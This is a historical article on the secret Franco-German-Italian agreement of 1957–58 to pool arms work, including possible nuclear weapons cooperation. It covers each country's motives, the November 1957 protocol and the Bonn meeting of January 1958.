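# The Franco-German-Italian nuclear weapons agreement of 1957–58

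## What rules and shortages shaped nuclear choices in Western Europe by 1956?

The Franco-German-Italian nuclear weapons agreement of 1957–58 was a secret plan by three NATO members to pool part of their arms work, including work on nuclear arms. The defence ministers Jacques Chaban-Delmas of France, Franz Josef Strauss of West Germany and Paolo Emilio Taviani of Italy signed its founding protocol on 25 November 1957. In April 1958 they agreed to share the cost of a French uranium enrichment plant. After Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June, his government suspended the nuclear part, but cooperation on conventional arms continued. Officials and historians call the scheme F-I-G, after the three countries' initials.

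In 1956, France, West Germany and Italy had no nuclear weapons of their own, but they belonged to NATO, which had just made such weapons central to its defence. The United States was the only ally with a large stockpile, and US law prohibited sharing knowledge of how to make them.

### Two routes to fissile material

By the 1950s, states seeking nuclear weapons had more difficulty obtaining fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb) than mastering the science. Lahti (2009) treats this as the main hurdle for any state in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a study of American policy towards West Germany and Israel. States could overcome this hurdle in two ways.

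One route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor operates. A chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. The reactor can run on natural uranium, which several countries had for sale, so a buyer had a fair chance of finding some without conditions attached. Some reactors of this type also need heavy water, which not every state could produce in quantity.

The other route is enrichment, or isotope separation. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. The isotopes are chemically alike, so a plant has to sort them by a very small difference in weight. Gaseous diffusion, the working method of the time, forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass enriched the uranium so little that a plant needed an enormous chain of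 them, with pumps running constantly, and the electricity bill alone put the method beyond most states. Lahti notes that such a plant was also hard to hide or pass off as a civilian venture. The centrifuge, which needs far less power, was still under development. Buying enriched uranium for a weapon was not an option either, because the United States was the only possible seller outside the communist world and it demanded safeguards, or checks against military use.

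France started with plutonium, as a country with reactors and not much money would. In *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, Soutou (2011) describes this route as simpler overall than enriching uranium to 90 per cent, with the separation plant as its most delicate installation.

The first French reactor started up in 1948, and French chemists had extracted small amounts of plutonium by 1949. In 1952 parliament approved a plan to produce more than 50 kilograms of plutonium a year. By Soutou's figures, a bomb takes between five and ten kilograms, so this would be enough for at least five bombs a year. The plan was officially civilian, but Soutou thinks the quantity of plutonium and the design of the three reactors make the military intentions behind it obvious.

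A dispute over another treaty supports his view. In the same year, France signed the European Defence Community treaty, which would have created a common Western European army and barred any member from making more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, a hundredth of what the French parliament had just voted for. Parliament rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954. Soutou considers the plutonium limit one of the essential reasons, and the least known. Most accounts put more emphasis on the fear of German soldiers and the loss of a national army, but France plainly could not have carried out its plutonium plan while keeping to the treaty.

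It is harder to say when France decided to build a bomb. Historians often give 26 December 1954, when prime minister Pierre Mendès France discussed the matter with his ministers, and a secret committee for military applications followed in 1956. Yet at the end of June 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, still described the French as considering the step. Lahti observes that governments tend to put off an explicit decision because making one early is politically risky and usually unnecessary, since the reactors have to come first and civilian purposes can justify them. France in 1956 fits that description. It had reactors, a plutonium programme and experienced staff, but no enrichment plant, and it was also paying for a war in Algeria.

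### American law and the British exception

American help would have been the quickest way to relieve these shortages, but American law ruled it out. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, commonly called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, set up a programme to control scientific and technical information about atomic energy. It moved the field from the army to a five-member civilian commission but, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) site, it kept the rigid secrecy of the wartime bomb project. The American government could not help any foreign country with nuclear weapons, including Britain, whose scientists had taken part in the wartime project.

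Congress loosened the rule slightly twice before 1956. In 1951 it passed *Public Law 235*, which allowed certain secret data to go to other nations under restrictions, after a determination by the President and notice to a congressional committee. Eisenhower wanted much more. He told his officials in 1953 that nuclear weapons should "be treated like other weapons", and early the next year he asked Congress for authority to give allies what they needed for planning and training. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened up civilian technology and materials, as his Atoms for Peace programme required, but allowed little sharing of weapons information. Allies who contributed significantly to the common defence could learn details such as a bomb's external characteristics, enough to plan for its use.

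U.S. law kept the methods of making nuclear weapons secret. The relevant provisions, still in force in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, forbid exchanging "Restricted Data" with other nations, apart from listed exceptions, until there are effective and enforceable international safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. Even where the Code permits civilian cooperation, it excludes data on the "design or fabrication of atomic weapons".

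Britain got round the law by developing its own weapons. It exploded its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, becoming the third nuclear power after the United States and the Soviet Union. CVCE's *Deterrence*, a documentary collection on European defence, dates its first thermonuclear bomb to 15 May 1957. The United States then favoured Britain over its other allies. In the mid-1950s, British troops were the only ones besides the Americans to receive battlefield nuclear weapons and training in them. In July 1958 Congress amended the Act again to let the President transfer nuclear material and the non-nuclear parts of weapons to an ally that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", which, according to Lahti, meant Britain in practice.

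The amendment came after the F-I-G protocol, but anyone who compared Britain's position with France's could already see that an ally earned American help by getting most of the way to a bomb without it. A law meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading thus gave a determined ally a reason to keep working on its own, though France had no assurance that it would eventually receive help. Soutou finds that France never obtained close exchanges with Washington, even after its first test in 1960, and that limited help began only under President Nixon.

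### Euratom and the cheap uranium

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, was a joint body for the civilian use of nuclear energy. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg negotiated it from 1955 and signed its treaty in March 1957. It owned and inspected the members' civilian nuclear materials but did not inspect materials set aside for defence.

The French had insisted on that last point. Early drafts would have banned military work, largely to keep the Germans from it, and because European treaties rested on equal rights, France would have had to give up the bomb too. The exemption saved the French programme but left an inequality that irritated the West German government. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, accepted it reluctantly. In the autumn of 1956 he told his cabinet that Euratom would eventually give West Germany a way to get nuclear weapons.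 Lahti thinks Adenauer partly meant this and was partly trying to win over the several ministers who disliked the treaty.

France had also hoped that Euratom's six members would jointly pay for an enrichment plant. In February 1956, however, the American government offered to sell its partners large amounts of enriched uranium for peaceful purposes, and the low prices it published that autumn made buying uranium for power stations cheaper than producing it. It also declined to supply secret technology for a European plant. The American uranium came with safeguards that made it useless to anyone who wanted it for weapons. Adenauer, meanwhile, would not agree to Euratom money for a plant while France alone stayed free to build bombs. By the time the six signed the treaty, the civilian case for a European plant had weakened, and France still had no enriched uranium of its own.

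### NATO's turn to nuclear weapons

The demand for nuclear arms in Western Europe came largely from NATO's own strategy. The alliance's governments did not believe they had enough soldiers to stop a Soviet attack, and soldiers were expensive. Around 1953 the Eisenhower administration began to rely on "tactical" nuclear weapons, smaller or shorter-range ones for use on the battlefield, as a substitute for manpower. It backed them with the threat of all-out nuclear war, which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called "massive retaliation" early in 1954. The Europeans were to supply most of the ground troops, and the Americans the nuclear forces.

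This division of labour worried both the Italians and the West Germans. Massimo Magistrati, a senior Italian diplomat, remarked in 1953 that only countries with access to nuclear weapons would make the crucial decisions in the alliance. *Italy's Nuclear Choices* (Nuti, 2011) quotes him as typical of a generation of Italian officials who cared greatly about Italy's rank. The West Germans had a more pressing worry because their country was the likely battlefield. In June 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war, and its much publicised conclusion was that such a war would devastate Germany. In July 1956 the press reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted deep cuts in conventional forces, including those abroad. Radford and the administration denied having any such plan, but the reports still alarmed Adenauer. He took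 them as a sign that American troops might leave and that West German troops would remain as infantry in a nuclear war controlled by others.

His government had been stressing conventional forces, where the German contribution counted, but it then asked for the most modern weapons for its own army too. Strauss, who became defence minister that autumn, joined four NATO colleagues at the end of 1956 in requesting tactical nuclear weapons for European forces. The Americans had been placing such weapons in West Germany since the mid-1950s, including the Matador missile, which had a range of 1,100 kilometres, but they kept them with their own units.

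Doubt about the American promise to defend Western Europe underlay all this. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, a president might not be willing to start a nuclear war for Hamburg or Milan. Lahti thinks this doubt was exaggerated, because an attacker has to fear even a modest chance of retaliation. That logic is probably right, but it did little to calm governments whose survival depended on what the president would do. The doubt became much less abstract for the French government in the autumn of 1956.

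### What Suez taught Paris

In July 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian leader, nationalised the Suez Canal. In late October, France, Britain and Israel agreed at Sèvres, outside Paris, that Israeli troops would invade the Sinai and that French and British troops would then intervene, claiming to protect the canal but aiming to bring Nasser down. French and British troops landed in early November. The Soviet government hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris, the American government put heavy financial and diplomatic pressure on its allies, and the operation ended within days.

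French leaders concluded from Suez that the United States would not protect them where its interests differed from theirs, and that a country without nuclear weapons had no reply to a nuclear threat. Britain's experience fits that lesson badly, since it had possessed the bomb for four years and gave way under the same American pressure. The French programme was already well along before the landings, with its first reactors and a plutonium plan in place, but Suez weakened its opponents in France. Histories of the French bomb commonly credit the crisis with speeding up the programme, and the political effect does seem to have been large.

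On 25 October 1956, days before the Suez invasion, the French government decided to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant. Soutou regards this help as evidently given in return for the consent of David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, who had been very reluctant to join the Sèvres plan. The French foreign ministry opposed the decision because it feared the American and Soviet reaction. France also gained technically, because the Israelis had sold it a new process for making heavy water. A French government had thus exchanged nuclear help for a partner's cooperation a year before the F-I-G protocol.

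### West Germany and Italy at the start

West Germany had nearly the reverse of the French problem, with money, a strong chemical industry and makers of precision machine tools, but hardly any nuclear programme. Real work began only after the country regained sovereignty in 1955. Adenauer created a ministry for atomic affairs that autumn, with Strauss as its first head, and signed a research agreement with the United States early in 1956. Research centres followed within the year at Karlsruhe, Jülich and, for ship propulsion, Geesthacht. American officials expected the West Germans to catch up with the leading countries fairly soon.

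The constraint on West Germany was political. In the Paris Agreements of October 1954, it had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons on its territory as a condition of rearming and joining NATO. In a survey in the spring of 1957, more than 70 per cent of West Germans opposed storing nuclear weapons in the country or giving them to its army. That April, eighteen leading atomic scientists declared in Göttingen that they would take no part in weapons work, while praising civilian nuclear research.

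Italy was legally freer. Its peace treaty after the Second World War had limited its armed forces, but in 1951 the NATO allies agreed to cancel the military clauses, leaving no formal bar on the arms it could choose. But it lacked physicists willing to work on weapons. Edoardo Amaldi led Italy's main school of nuclear physics, the group around Enrico Fermi, after Fermi left for America. In 1941 Amaldi and his colleagues stopped all nuclear research because they feared the government would ask them for a weapon. After the war he was willing to help the defence ministry only with studies of protection against nuclear weapons. Nuti concludes that any military research had to proceed with second-rate scientists and against the opposition of the country's best.

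The split became institutional when the civilians got a national committee for nuclear research in 1952 and the armed forces set up their own centre for military applications, CAMEN, in 1955. Between those years, the army lent a beach facility at Nettuno, near Rome, to Ubaldo Loschi, an amateur who proposed to set off a thermonuclear explosion with electromagnetic waves. The attempt failed. Nuti tells the story as farce, but it also suggests how little expert advice the soldiers had.

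For Italian governments, cooperation with the United States was the more promising option. In October 1955 the United States established a new force in northern Italy, and the Italian government knew that the force might bring tactical nuclear weapons. The Italians asked for as little publicity as possible and bargained hard over who would pay for the housing. They hoped to gain standing in the alliance, which a weak national programme could hardly have given them.

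### The fourth-country problem

With the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already armed, American officials called the prospect of another country acquiring nuclear weapons the "fourth-country problem", or the "nth-country problem" when they were thinking further ahead. The second name describes the difficulty better, because each new nuclear power hopes that nobody will follow, but its success gives the next country a reason to try. Melissen (1994), in *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959*, writes that several European countries seemed close to the nuclear threshold in the late 1950s and the 1960s.

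Stassen gave the strongest warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons. In May 1955 he told Eisenhower that within a decade Britain, Canada, France, Japan and China would probably have an important nuclear capability, and that Germany, India and Argentina might too. A year later he thought there could be 15 to 20 nuclear powers quite soon, and warned that governments would be hard to dissuade once they had decided to acquire nuclear weapons. Proliferation was much slower than he forecast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not share his alarm, and argued in 1957 that nuclear forces in allied hands would benefit the United States.

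The first coordinated American intelligence estimate on the subject, from June 1957, was more measured and more useful than Stassen's assessment. The intelligence agencies judged that up to ten states could make at least a few weapons within ten years. They expected a French weapons programme to lead West Germany to follow despite its promises, though it would probably seek a regional arrangement first. They estimated that West Germany would need up to ten years to produce a weapon after deciding to do so, or five if it could get highly enriched uranium from abroad.

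## Why did France, West Germany and Italy turn to one another?

In June 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that West Germany would look for a regional arrangement before building its own bomb. West Germany had already begun to form one with France. The two governments had agreed on joint arms research in January, and they signed a further protocol in June. The idea of sharing nuclear work had started earlier, with French officers.

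### A pool for three countries

In 1954 several senior French officers, including General Clément Blanc, began to propose a European atomic force that would rely on French and German science and money. In his chapter on the Italian side of F-I-G in *Nuclear Italy* (edited by Bini and Londero, 2017), Massimiliano Moretti finds no role for Italy in these early plans.

Heuser (1995), in *European Strategists and European Identity*, dates the first interest in such a force to just after the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community. By her account, the reasoning was that the Atlantic might shield the United States from the worst of a war in Europe, but Soviet forces might get from the Elbe to the Rhine within days, so the French had as much reason as the Germans to stop an attack in West Germany. A nuclear threat from neighbours who would share Germany's fate was therefore more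 believable than one from Washington.

The problem with an integrated force was who would decide when to fire. Heuser thinks such a force made no sense without a European government to command it, and the French parliament had just rejected the proposal that came closest to creating one. Few people took up the idea at the time.

The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, planned a European armaments pool with France, West Germany and Italy at its core. His advisers described the plan to Pietro Quaroni, the Italian ambassador in Paris, in December 1954, the month in which Mendès France discussed the bomb with his ministers. They said the pool might cover only three fields: atomic, electronic and aviation. They thought Italy had its limitations, but they could not conceive of a scheme between the French and the Germans alone. Mendès France did see one Italian asset in Enrico Fermi, whom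 he hoped to bring back to Europe, but Fermi had died by the time Quaroni reported this on 10 December.

Over the next weeks, Quaroni concluded that Mendès France wanted to revive the defence community in a smaller form, as the start of a European "third force" between the Americans and the Soviets. The three countries would together make atomic and thermonuclear bombs, their electronics, and the aircraft or missiles to carry them. Quaroni called this "terribly illusory" and thought it would be out of reach for at least twenty years, though he allowed that the three might gain something from pooling their money and expertise. He was far too pessimistic about French weapons, since France exploded its first bomb in 1960 and a thermonuclear one in 1968, but no shared European force was ever built.

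Mendès France lost office in February 1955. Little remained of his proposed arms pool except a standing armaments committee in the Western European Union (WEU). The Paris Agreements had set up the WEU, a seven-nation defence body that included Britain, to oversee limits on arms.

### From Suez to the Sahara

The idea survived in private while the six governments negotiated Euratom. Quaroni kept hearing through back channels from Europeans who found the treaty frustrating. Moretti suggests that parallel secret military talks may have made it easier to accept a nuclear community that was outwardly so peaceful.

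The talks became more definite during the Suez crisis. Guy Mollet, by then the French prime minister, met Adenauer in Paris on 6 November 1956, the day the British and French governments halted their operation in Egypt. The French proposed closer cooperation in producing and supplying arms. The Germans answered that the two governments should prepare the measures together and then present them to the other WEU members, according to a file that Isenbergh (1957), the atomic energy specialist at the American embassy in Paris, sent to Washington in August 1957.

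At about the same time, a French memorandum made a more private proposal for a Franco-German technical committee to run military research and development. Adenauer's only doubt was what to do for Italy. His concern was probably more than a courtesy, since Mendès France's advisers had worried about the same thing two years earlier. Including Italy would make the committee look European, while a purely Franco-German one would remind neighbouring countries of the past.

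The West Germans did try to cooperate through the WEU, which existed for the purpose. In the second half of 1956, when its armaments committee was looking for ways to encourage joint research, they proposed that members share their laboratories and testing grounds. The other countries' first reaction was negative. In February 1957 a French defence official told the Americans that, in his view, the way to make progress was for pairs of countries, each with something the other wanted, to trade information and share facilities. France and West Germany were an obvious pair because France had testing grounds and West Germany had almost none.

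In January 1957, Strauss and senior officers toured research installations in western France and then Colomb-Béchar, a French base in the Algerian Sahara. General Adolf Heusinger, one of West Germany's most senior soldiers, said they wanted to find out which facilities the two countries could use together. The Germans were most interested in anti-aircraft missiles, a new tank and new anti-tank weapons.

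On this tour, on 16 and 17 January, the two defence ministers reached an agreement that is only a few lines long in the version their delegations gave NATO in February. Strauss and his French colleague, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, would set up a committee of at most fifteen officers and technicians to look for fields suited to joint research and experimental work. The ministers would keep NATO's Defence Production Committee informed of any special arrangements that followed, and would invite any NATO country that wished to take part.

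The ministers agreed to look for areas of cooperation, but they named no weapon and set no budget or timetable. They provided for research and experiments but not for production, and they did not say who would own the results. They did not mention nuclear arms, even to rule them out.

Drawing on Soutou and other earlier historians, Moretti holds that the agreement obliquely implied nuclear cooperation. Even an oblique hint is hard to find in the version that went to NATO. Either the hint lies in the open-ended search for "fields", or the two governments kept a fuller text to themselves.

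Officials made conflicting statements that February about whether the programme would include nuclear weapons. German officials told Italian diplomats that the French were "especially" keen on research into nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, the French defence ministry said that the programme excluded atomic materials. Bourgès-Maunoury also saw no obstacle to making restricted items in France under joint auspices, testing them in Algeria and keeping stocks in both countries. The restricted items were presumably arms that West Germany had promised not to make.

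Each side had a reason to distort the truth. The French wanted to calm their allies, while the Germans wanted other countries to join and may have oversold the project. But both statements could be literally true, because scientists can do a great deal of work on a warhead before anyone supplies uranium or plutonium. On the whole, the German account seems the better guide to French intentions, because France was by then well into a weapons programme and had too little help with it.

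A second protocol followed on 6 June 1957 at Baden-Baden, the headquarters of the French forces in Germany. Moretti finds that it, too, hinted at possible nuclear cooperation. Changes of government in Paris usually put French projects at risk in those years, but Bourgès-Maunoury, who became prime minister that month, supported this one.

### What the French wanted

France was the only one of the three already paying for a bomb, and it was also paying for a war in Algeria. West Germany and Italy would have covered part of the bomb's cost. Soutou mentions this last among the French motives, but it can hardly have been minor, since France had just failed to get Euratom to finance an enrichment plant.

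The French also wanted German skill in chemistry and machine tools, both of which matter in isotope separation. They had employed many German scientists and engineers after 1945, and Soutou thinks this taught them that German nuclear research had got further by the end of the war than people often imagine even now. That may overstate the progress of the wartime project, which never got a reactor to run, but the belief could influence French officials even if it was wrong. The French hoped to get what Quaroni called "Fermi's heritage" from the Italians. They were probably fooling themselves, since Fermi was dead and his successor, Edoardo Amaldi, would not work on weapons.

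France also wanted a say in German rearmament, though the evidence for this motive is less direct. The European Defence Community had begun as a French scheme to let the Germans have soldiers without an army of their own, and Quaroni understood the armaments pool as an attempt to revive that scheme by another route. By 1957 the West Germans were equipping new forces from almost nothing. French officers on a joint committee with them would know what they were developing and could steer some of it towards French designs. Moretti reports from Soutou's work that France had large ambitions for conventional arms from the start. The new West German army had money to spend, which made it an attractive customer.

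According to Soutou, the more cautious French officials wanted the project to at least persuade the Americans to give nuclear weapons to the Europeans. Historians still disagree about how far the project was a bargaining move.

Soutou describes a political class deeply divided about helping other countries develop nuclear weapons. Some thought it acceptable, or even useful for escaping the superpowers' dominance. Others objected to nuclear weapons on principle, feared the instability they might bring, or did not want to fall out with the United States. That last concern had led the foreign ministry to oppose the deal with Israel, and Soutou finds the same divisions in later cases.

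A contradiction in French thinking underlay these quarrels. French leaders who still had the defeat of 1940 on their minds had come to equate having nuclear weapons with national independence. This view made them more sympathetic than the Americans to other countries' nuclear ambitions, but it was hard to reconcile with sharing the bomb. French governments could leave the contradiction unresolved as long as France had no bomb and not enough money.

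### Adenauer and Strauss

West Germany's motives are less clear, because historians disagree about what Adenauer wanted. Most think he grudgingly accepted the renunciation of 1954 in return for a place in the West. A smaller group believes he concealed his real aim of making West Germany a sovereign nuclear power. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, point out that both camps assume he wanted nuclear weapons and that only circumstances stopped him. They find no clear proof of this in the sources, which include the records of his conversations with foreign visitors, still mostly unpublished for the later 1950s.

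They see Adenauer instead as a man with two fears. The first was that the Germans were unsteady and easily led. He had come to think this after living through the fall of the Empire and of the Weimar Republic, losing his post as mayor of Cologne when Hitler came to power, and barely surviving three months in a Gestapo prison in 1944. He wanted to tie the Germans to the West so firmly that they could not drift away again, and a German national bomb did not fit that aim. His second fear was that a country without nuclear weapons would always depend on others, above all the United States, and rank below them. From the summer of 1956 he voiced legal reservations about the renunciation more and more openly.

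If Geppert and Löttel are right, a joint project appealed to Adenauer because it would give West Germany some access to nuclear weapons and some standing among the powers while also binding it more tightly to France, which a national project would not do. He could want a joint project without having decided whether he wanted a German bomb.

Strauss had fewer doubts. Schwarz (1989) describes him as the cabinet member who best understood how the civilian and military nuclear work of West Germany's allies fitted together. Strauss believed that his country had to catch up in both, in one form or another, and he pushed for it. In the summer and autumn of 1956 he argued for a "quality army", smaller than planned but with the most modern weapons. He had to persuade Adenauer before he could take the idea to NATO. As late as 20 September, the chancellor told his party's executive that he was not yet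 ready to give up the old plan.

Adenauer complained to confidants that Strauss told him too little and was hard to steer. Contemporaries, and many historians after them, inferred that Adenauer did not understand nuclear matters and left them to his minister. He had encouraged this idea in April 1957, when he told a press conference that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery. Schwarz thinks this picture is wrong. Adenauer's diary for 1957 is full of meetings on nuclear and defence questions, often with Strauss, the foreign minister and senior officers, and the records show that he was well briefed. Schwarz also notes that Adenauer knew how useful it was to have the public's anger fall on Strauss. But Schwarz cannot say whether Adenauer heard about everything that was going on, which is the most important question for F-I-G.

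Neither of them wanted to break with the United States. In Heuser's account, Strauss was early to look for alternatives to relying on the American guarantee alone. By 1958 he feared that once the two superpowers could destroy each other, the Soviet army might risk a quick conventional war in Europe, hoping the Americans would stay out. Yet at the end of 1961 he was still calling for closer ties with the United States inside NATO, through a common political body that could make binding decisions. He saw cooperation with France as insurance against the failure of an American guarantee he still wanted to keep.

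Neither man could ignore the physicists at home. On 19 November 1956, less than two weeks after the meeting with Mollet, the physicists who would later issue the Göttingen declaration met at Werner Heisenberg's house to draft a letter to Strauss. In a memoir passage quoted in Kollert (2000), Heisenberg recalls that in those years he doubted the new research centre at Karlsruhe, founded for peaceful purposes, could hold out for ever against people who would rather spend such large sums on something else. He was troubled that the decision-makers saw no firm line between civilian nuclear technology and weapons technology. A government facing scientists with these concerns had good reason to prefer nuclear work in foreign laboratories.

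### Italy's fear of exclusion

Italian officials wanted parity with the other large countries of Western Europe, but they knew that Italy was the weakest of the three partners. The Italian Supreme Defence Council discussed nuclear weapons several times in this period. In a chapter for Bini and Londero's book, Nuti reports that it always concluded that no European member of NATO could afford an effective deterrent by itself. Italy could therefore get a share in a deterrent only through another country.

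The Italians expected the Americans to share their weapons through NATO sooner or later, but they were never quite sure, so they kept a European option open as well. Nuti thinks Italian policymakers always had the idea of a European bomb somewhere in mind, sometimes as an alternative to American sharing and sometimes as a way to strengthen Europe's side of the alliance. Italy already pooled its coal and steel with its neighbours and was helping to found the Common Market and Euratom, which covered civilian nuclear energy, so pooling weapons with them too would not have seemed outlandish.

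Italy's most pressing motive was probably the fear of being left out. After German officials told them in February 1957 what the French had in mind, the Italians had to assume that France and West Germany might go ahead without them. Moretti believes the two countries probably would have, though they preferred to include Italy. James Zellerbach, the American ambassador in Rome, later described the Italian attitude in similar terms, saying that Italy had little money or technical talent to contribute but did not want to be left out if there was to be a three-country nuclear scheme.

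Historians disagree about why Italy took part. Nuti regards its participation as one more way of pressing the Americans to share nuclear weapons. Moretti thinks the Italians wanted European military cooperation for its own sake and would have treated an American counter-offer as a welcome extra. His argument is stronger for conventional arms, on which the three countries kept working together for years, than for nuclear ones.

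Italian diplomats, like French ones, were divided. Quaroni had dismissed the pool in 1955, but by March 1958 he saw a political use for the partnership, as a way to keep watch on an unstable France, much as some Frenchmen hoped to keep watch on the Germans. His change of mind had little to do with the bomb. He thought Italy and West Germany might steady France by turning the arms agreement into something closer to an alliance. Vittorio Zoppi, another senior diplomat, doubted that anyone could restrain France in that way, and Moretti considers him the more realistic of the two.

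### Sputnik and the Gaillard cabinet

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A rocket that can do that can also carry a warhead to another continent, so Europeans who already doubted the American promise to defend them could now cite Sputnik as evidence. Soutou names Soviet nuclear progress and Sputnik as the immediate spur to the three-country agreements. In his account, the French concluded that nuclear weapons based in the United States could no longer deter an attack on Europe by themselves, so some had to be in European hands.

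The American response to Sputnik made matters worse for the French government. Late in October, Eisenhower met Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, in Washington and promised to ask Congress to relax the Atomic Energy Act. Their joint declaration mentioned other friendly countries too, but Britain was the obvious beneficiary, and France had no comparable promise.

Félix Gaillard became prime minister in early November. He knew the subject better than most of his predecessors because, as a junior minister, he had put forward the plutonium plan that parliament approved in 1952. In mid-November his cabinet discussed nuclear weapons privately. Moretti, relying on an earlier book by Soutou, reports that the ministers agreed to consider producing nuclear weapons with financial and scientific help from West Germany and Italy if the United States and Britain went on discriminating against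 their partners.

The condition left the Americans a way to head the project off, and the word "considers" committed the cabinet to little. But France's work on its own bomb was going ahead whatever the Americans did. The ministers left open whether the Germans and Italians would help pay for the weapons and, if so, what they would get in return. Within days Chaban-Delmas, the new defence minister, was discussing terms with Strauss.

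## What did the three ministers agree in November 1957 and April 1958?

Chaban-Delmas and Strauss settled the outline between themselves around 20 November 1957, a few days after the French cabinet had considered making nuclear weapons with German and Italian help. Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister, wrote to his ambassadors in Bonn and Rome about it that day. According to Moretti (2017) in *A Never-Ending Story*, his chapter for Bini and Londero, France and West Germany aimed to cooperate closely in producing aircraft and missiles and to take a common approach to nuclear research.

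This was a large step because the January agreement at Colomb-Béchar had not covered production. The two ministers were more careful about nuclear work. According to Moretti's summary, they spoke only of research, which could mean anything from reactor physics to warhead design.

Taviani joined within about a week, and the three-country protocol adopted the terms France and West Germany had already worked out. Italy got the place its diplomats had feared losing but seems to have had little part in writing the terms.

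### 25 or 28 November?

The published French diplomatic documents date the protocol 25 November 1957, while Italian sources date it 28 November. Moretti uses the later date and says the ministers signed in Rome, although his footnote cites the French text with the earlier date. The Italian *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) also traces the whole arrangement to a protocol of 28 November.

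The safer date for the document itself is 25 November, because it is printed with the text, while 28 November is a date that officials repeated thirty months later. Still, the Italians are unlikely to have invented a date for their own minister's signature. Perhaps the three countries finished the text on the 25th and the ministers signed it in Rome on the 28th, which would explain both dates, though no source confirms this. Nothing suggests that there were two different protocols.

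### What the November protocol covered

The Italian Ministry of Defense wrote in a summary for Giulio Andreotti, who was defence minister by 1960, that the three ministers had decided to collaborate closely on military concepts and armaments. They would coordinate their resources and their scientific, technical and industrial means, and join forces especially on problems specific to Europe.

The term "military concepts" covered more than equipment. The minutes of the WEU Council (1958) record the French case for a joint regional programme. Because of financial, technical and industrial difficulties, France wanted the partners to bring their ideas on how to organise, use and equip their forces into line with NATO's directives. The officers would therefore have to agree on how to fight as well as on what to build. This was sensible, since armies that planned to use tanks differently would probably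 not agree on a design.

The phrase about European problems is vaguer, which was probably convenient. It plainly covered projects such as a tank suited to European terrain, which the ministers discussed in January. It could also cover a nuclear force in European hands, which French officers had been proposing since 1954.

According to the WEU Council, the partners promised to inform the armaments committees of both the WEU and NATO about the weapons they had selected, so that other states could take part. Because the promise applied to weapons the three had already chosen, a newcomer could help to make a weapon such as the tank but would have no say in choosing it.

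Moretti writes that the protocol "contemplated the possibility of atomic military cooperation", wording that promises very little. The ministers apparently agreed that they could work together on nuclear arms and left the substance to later talks. Neither Moretti nor Soutou, in his essay on French non-proliferation policy, reports a clause on warhead design, how many warheads would be built or who would control them.

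Taviani likewise recalled in his memoirs that the ministers dealt with many conventional questions and also discussed a possible European atomic defence. Moretti infers from this that the conventional talks were more numerous and less vague than the nuclear ones, and he thinks historians have generally overemphasised the bomb. He may be right about the quantity of work, but a former minister had reasons to play down the nuclear part in his memoirs, and France's partners cared about it enough to want reassurance. In late May 1958 the French told them that the new government of Pierre Pflimlin would apply the November protocol "in its entirety". The French probably made this promise because the protocol contained something that a new government might want to drop.

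### A secret text and a public description

The ministers kept the protocol secret and gave their allies a milder account of it. NATO received a memorandum on 16 December. Jean Chauvel, the French ambassador in London, handed the same memorandum to the WEU's secretary-general at a council meeting on 12 February 1958. His report of the meeting, *Télégramme de Jean Chauvel à Christian Pineau sur la coopération franco-germano-italienne* (Chauvel, 1958), reached Paris that afternoon.

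Chauvel told the council that the three-country talks were of the same kind as the arms agreements that pairs of WEU members had already signed. The British delegate then asked whether the three governments had signed a formal agreement, which they had. The Dutch and Belgian delegates also pressed for an answer and asked to see the documents. Chauvel and his German and Italian colleagues took note of the requests, and he reports no further answer.

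The British delegate also wanted to know which weapons the agreement covered. The German ambassador read out a prepared statement listing rockets, guided missiles, aircraft and conventional equipment for the army and navy. He said West Germany's interest in atomic energy was mainly in research on propulsion for submarines and other ships.

He was describing what he called the Bonn agreements, which the ministers had reached three weeks earlier, and he did not mention the November protocol. Talking about Bonn let the partners give a fairly accurate account of their current work without revealing what they had signed first. The Italian ambassador added that other countries would be able to join, but that it was too early to set a procedure.

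### The Bonn meeting of January 1958

The three ministers met in Bonn on 21 January, a week after Taviani had told American diplomats about the nuclear plans. They privately agreed to suspend the nuclear part, but publicly announced a good deal of progress on everything else.

The N.Z. Press Association's *France, Germany, Italy End Defence Talks*, a newspaper report from the same week, summarises their communiqué. The three countries were impatient with NATO's slow progress in standardising weapons and would go ahead on their own. Strauss had often complained about the delay, with good reason, since the only weapon the allies had agreed on so far was a Belgian rifle.

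The projects under discussion included a 30-ton tank with a low silhouette, tactical missiles, and common radios, small arms and vehicles. France hoped to sell the West Germans its Mirage fighter. The West Germans wanted a line of radar stations across the continent and a complete division of labour, in which each country would make the weapons it could best supply and put them into a common pool. The report does not mention nuclear arms, but applying the same principle to them would have left the warheads to France, the only partner working on one.

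The meeting's lasting result was the Tripartite Military Committee. According to the editors' note to Chauvel's telegram in the French documents, a central committee of senior officers would supervise working groups. For each type of weapon, a group would look for the cheapest and most rational solution at every stage from scientific research to mass production. The ministers presented the scheme as a pilot for wider cooperation in NATO and the WEU and denied that it would be a three-country monopoly.

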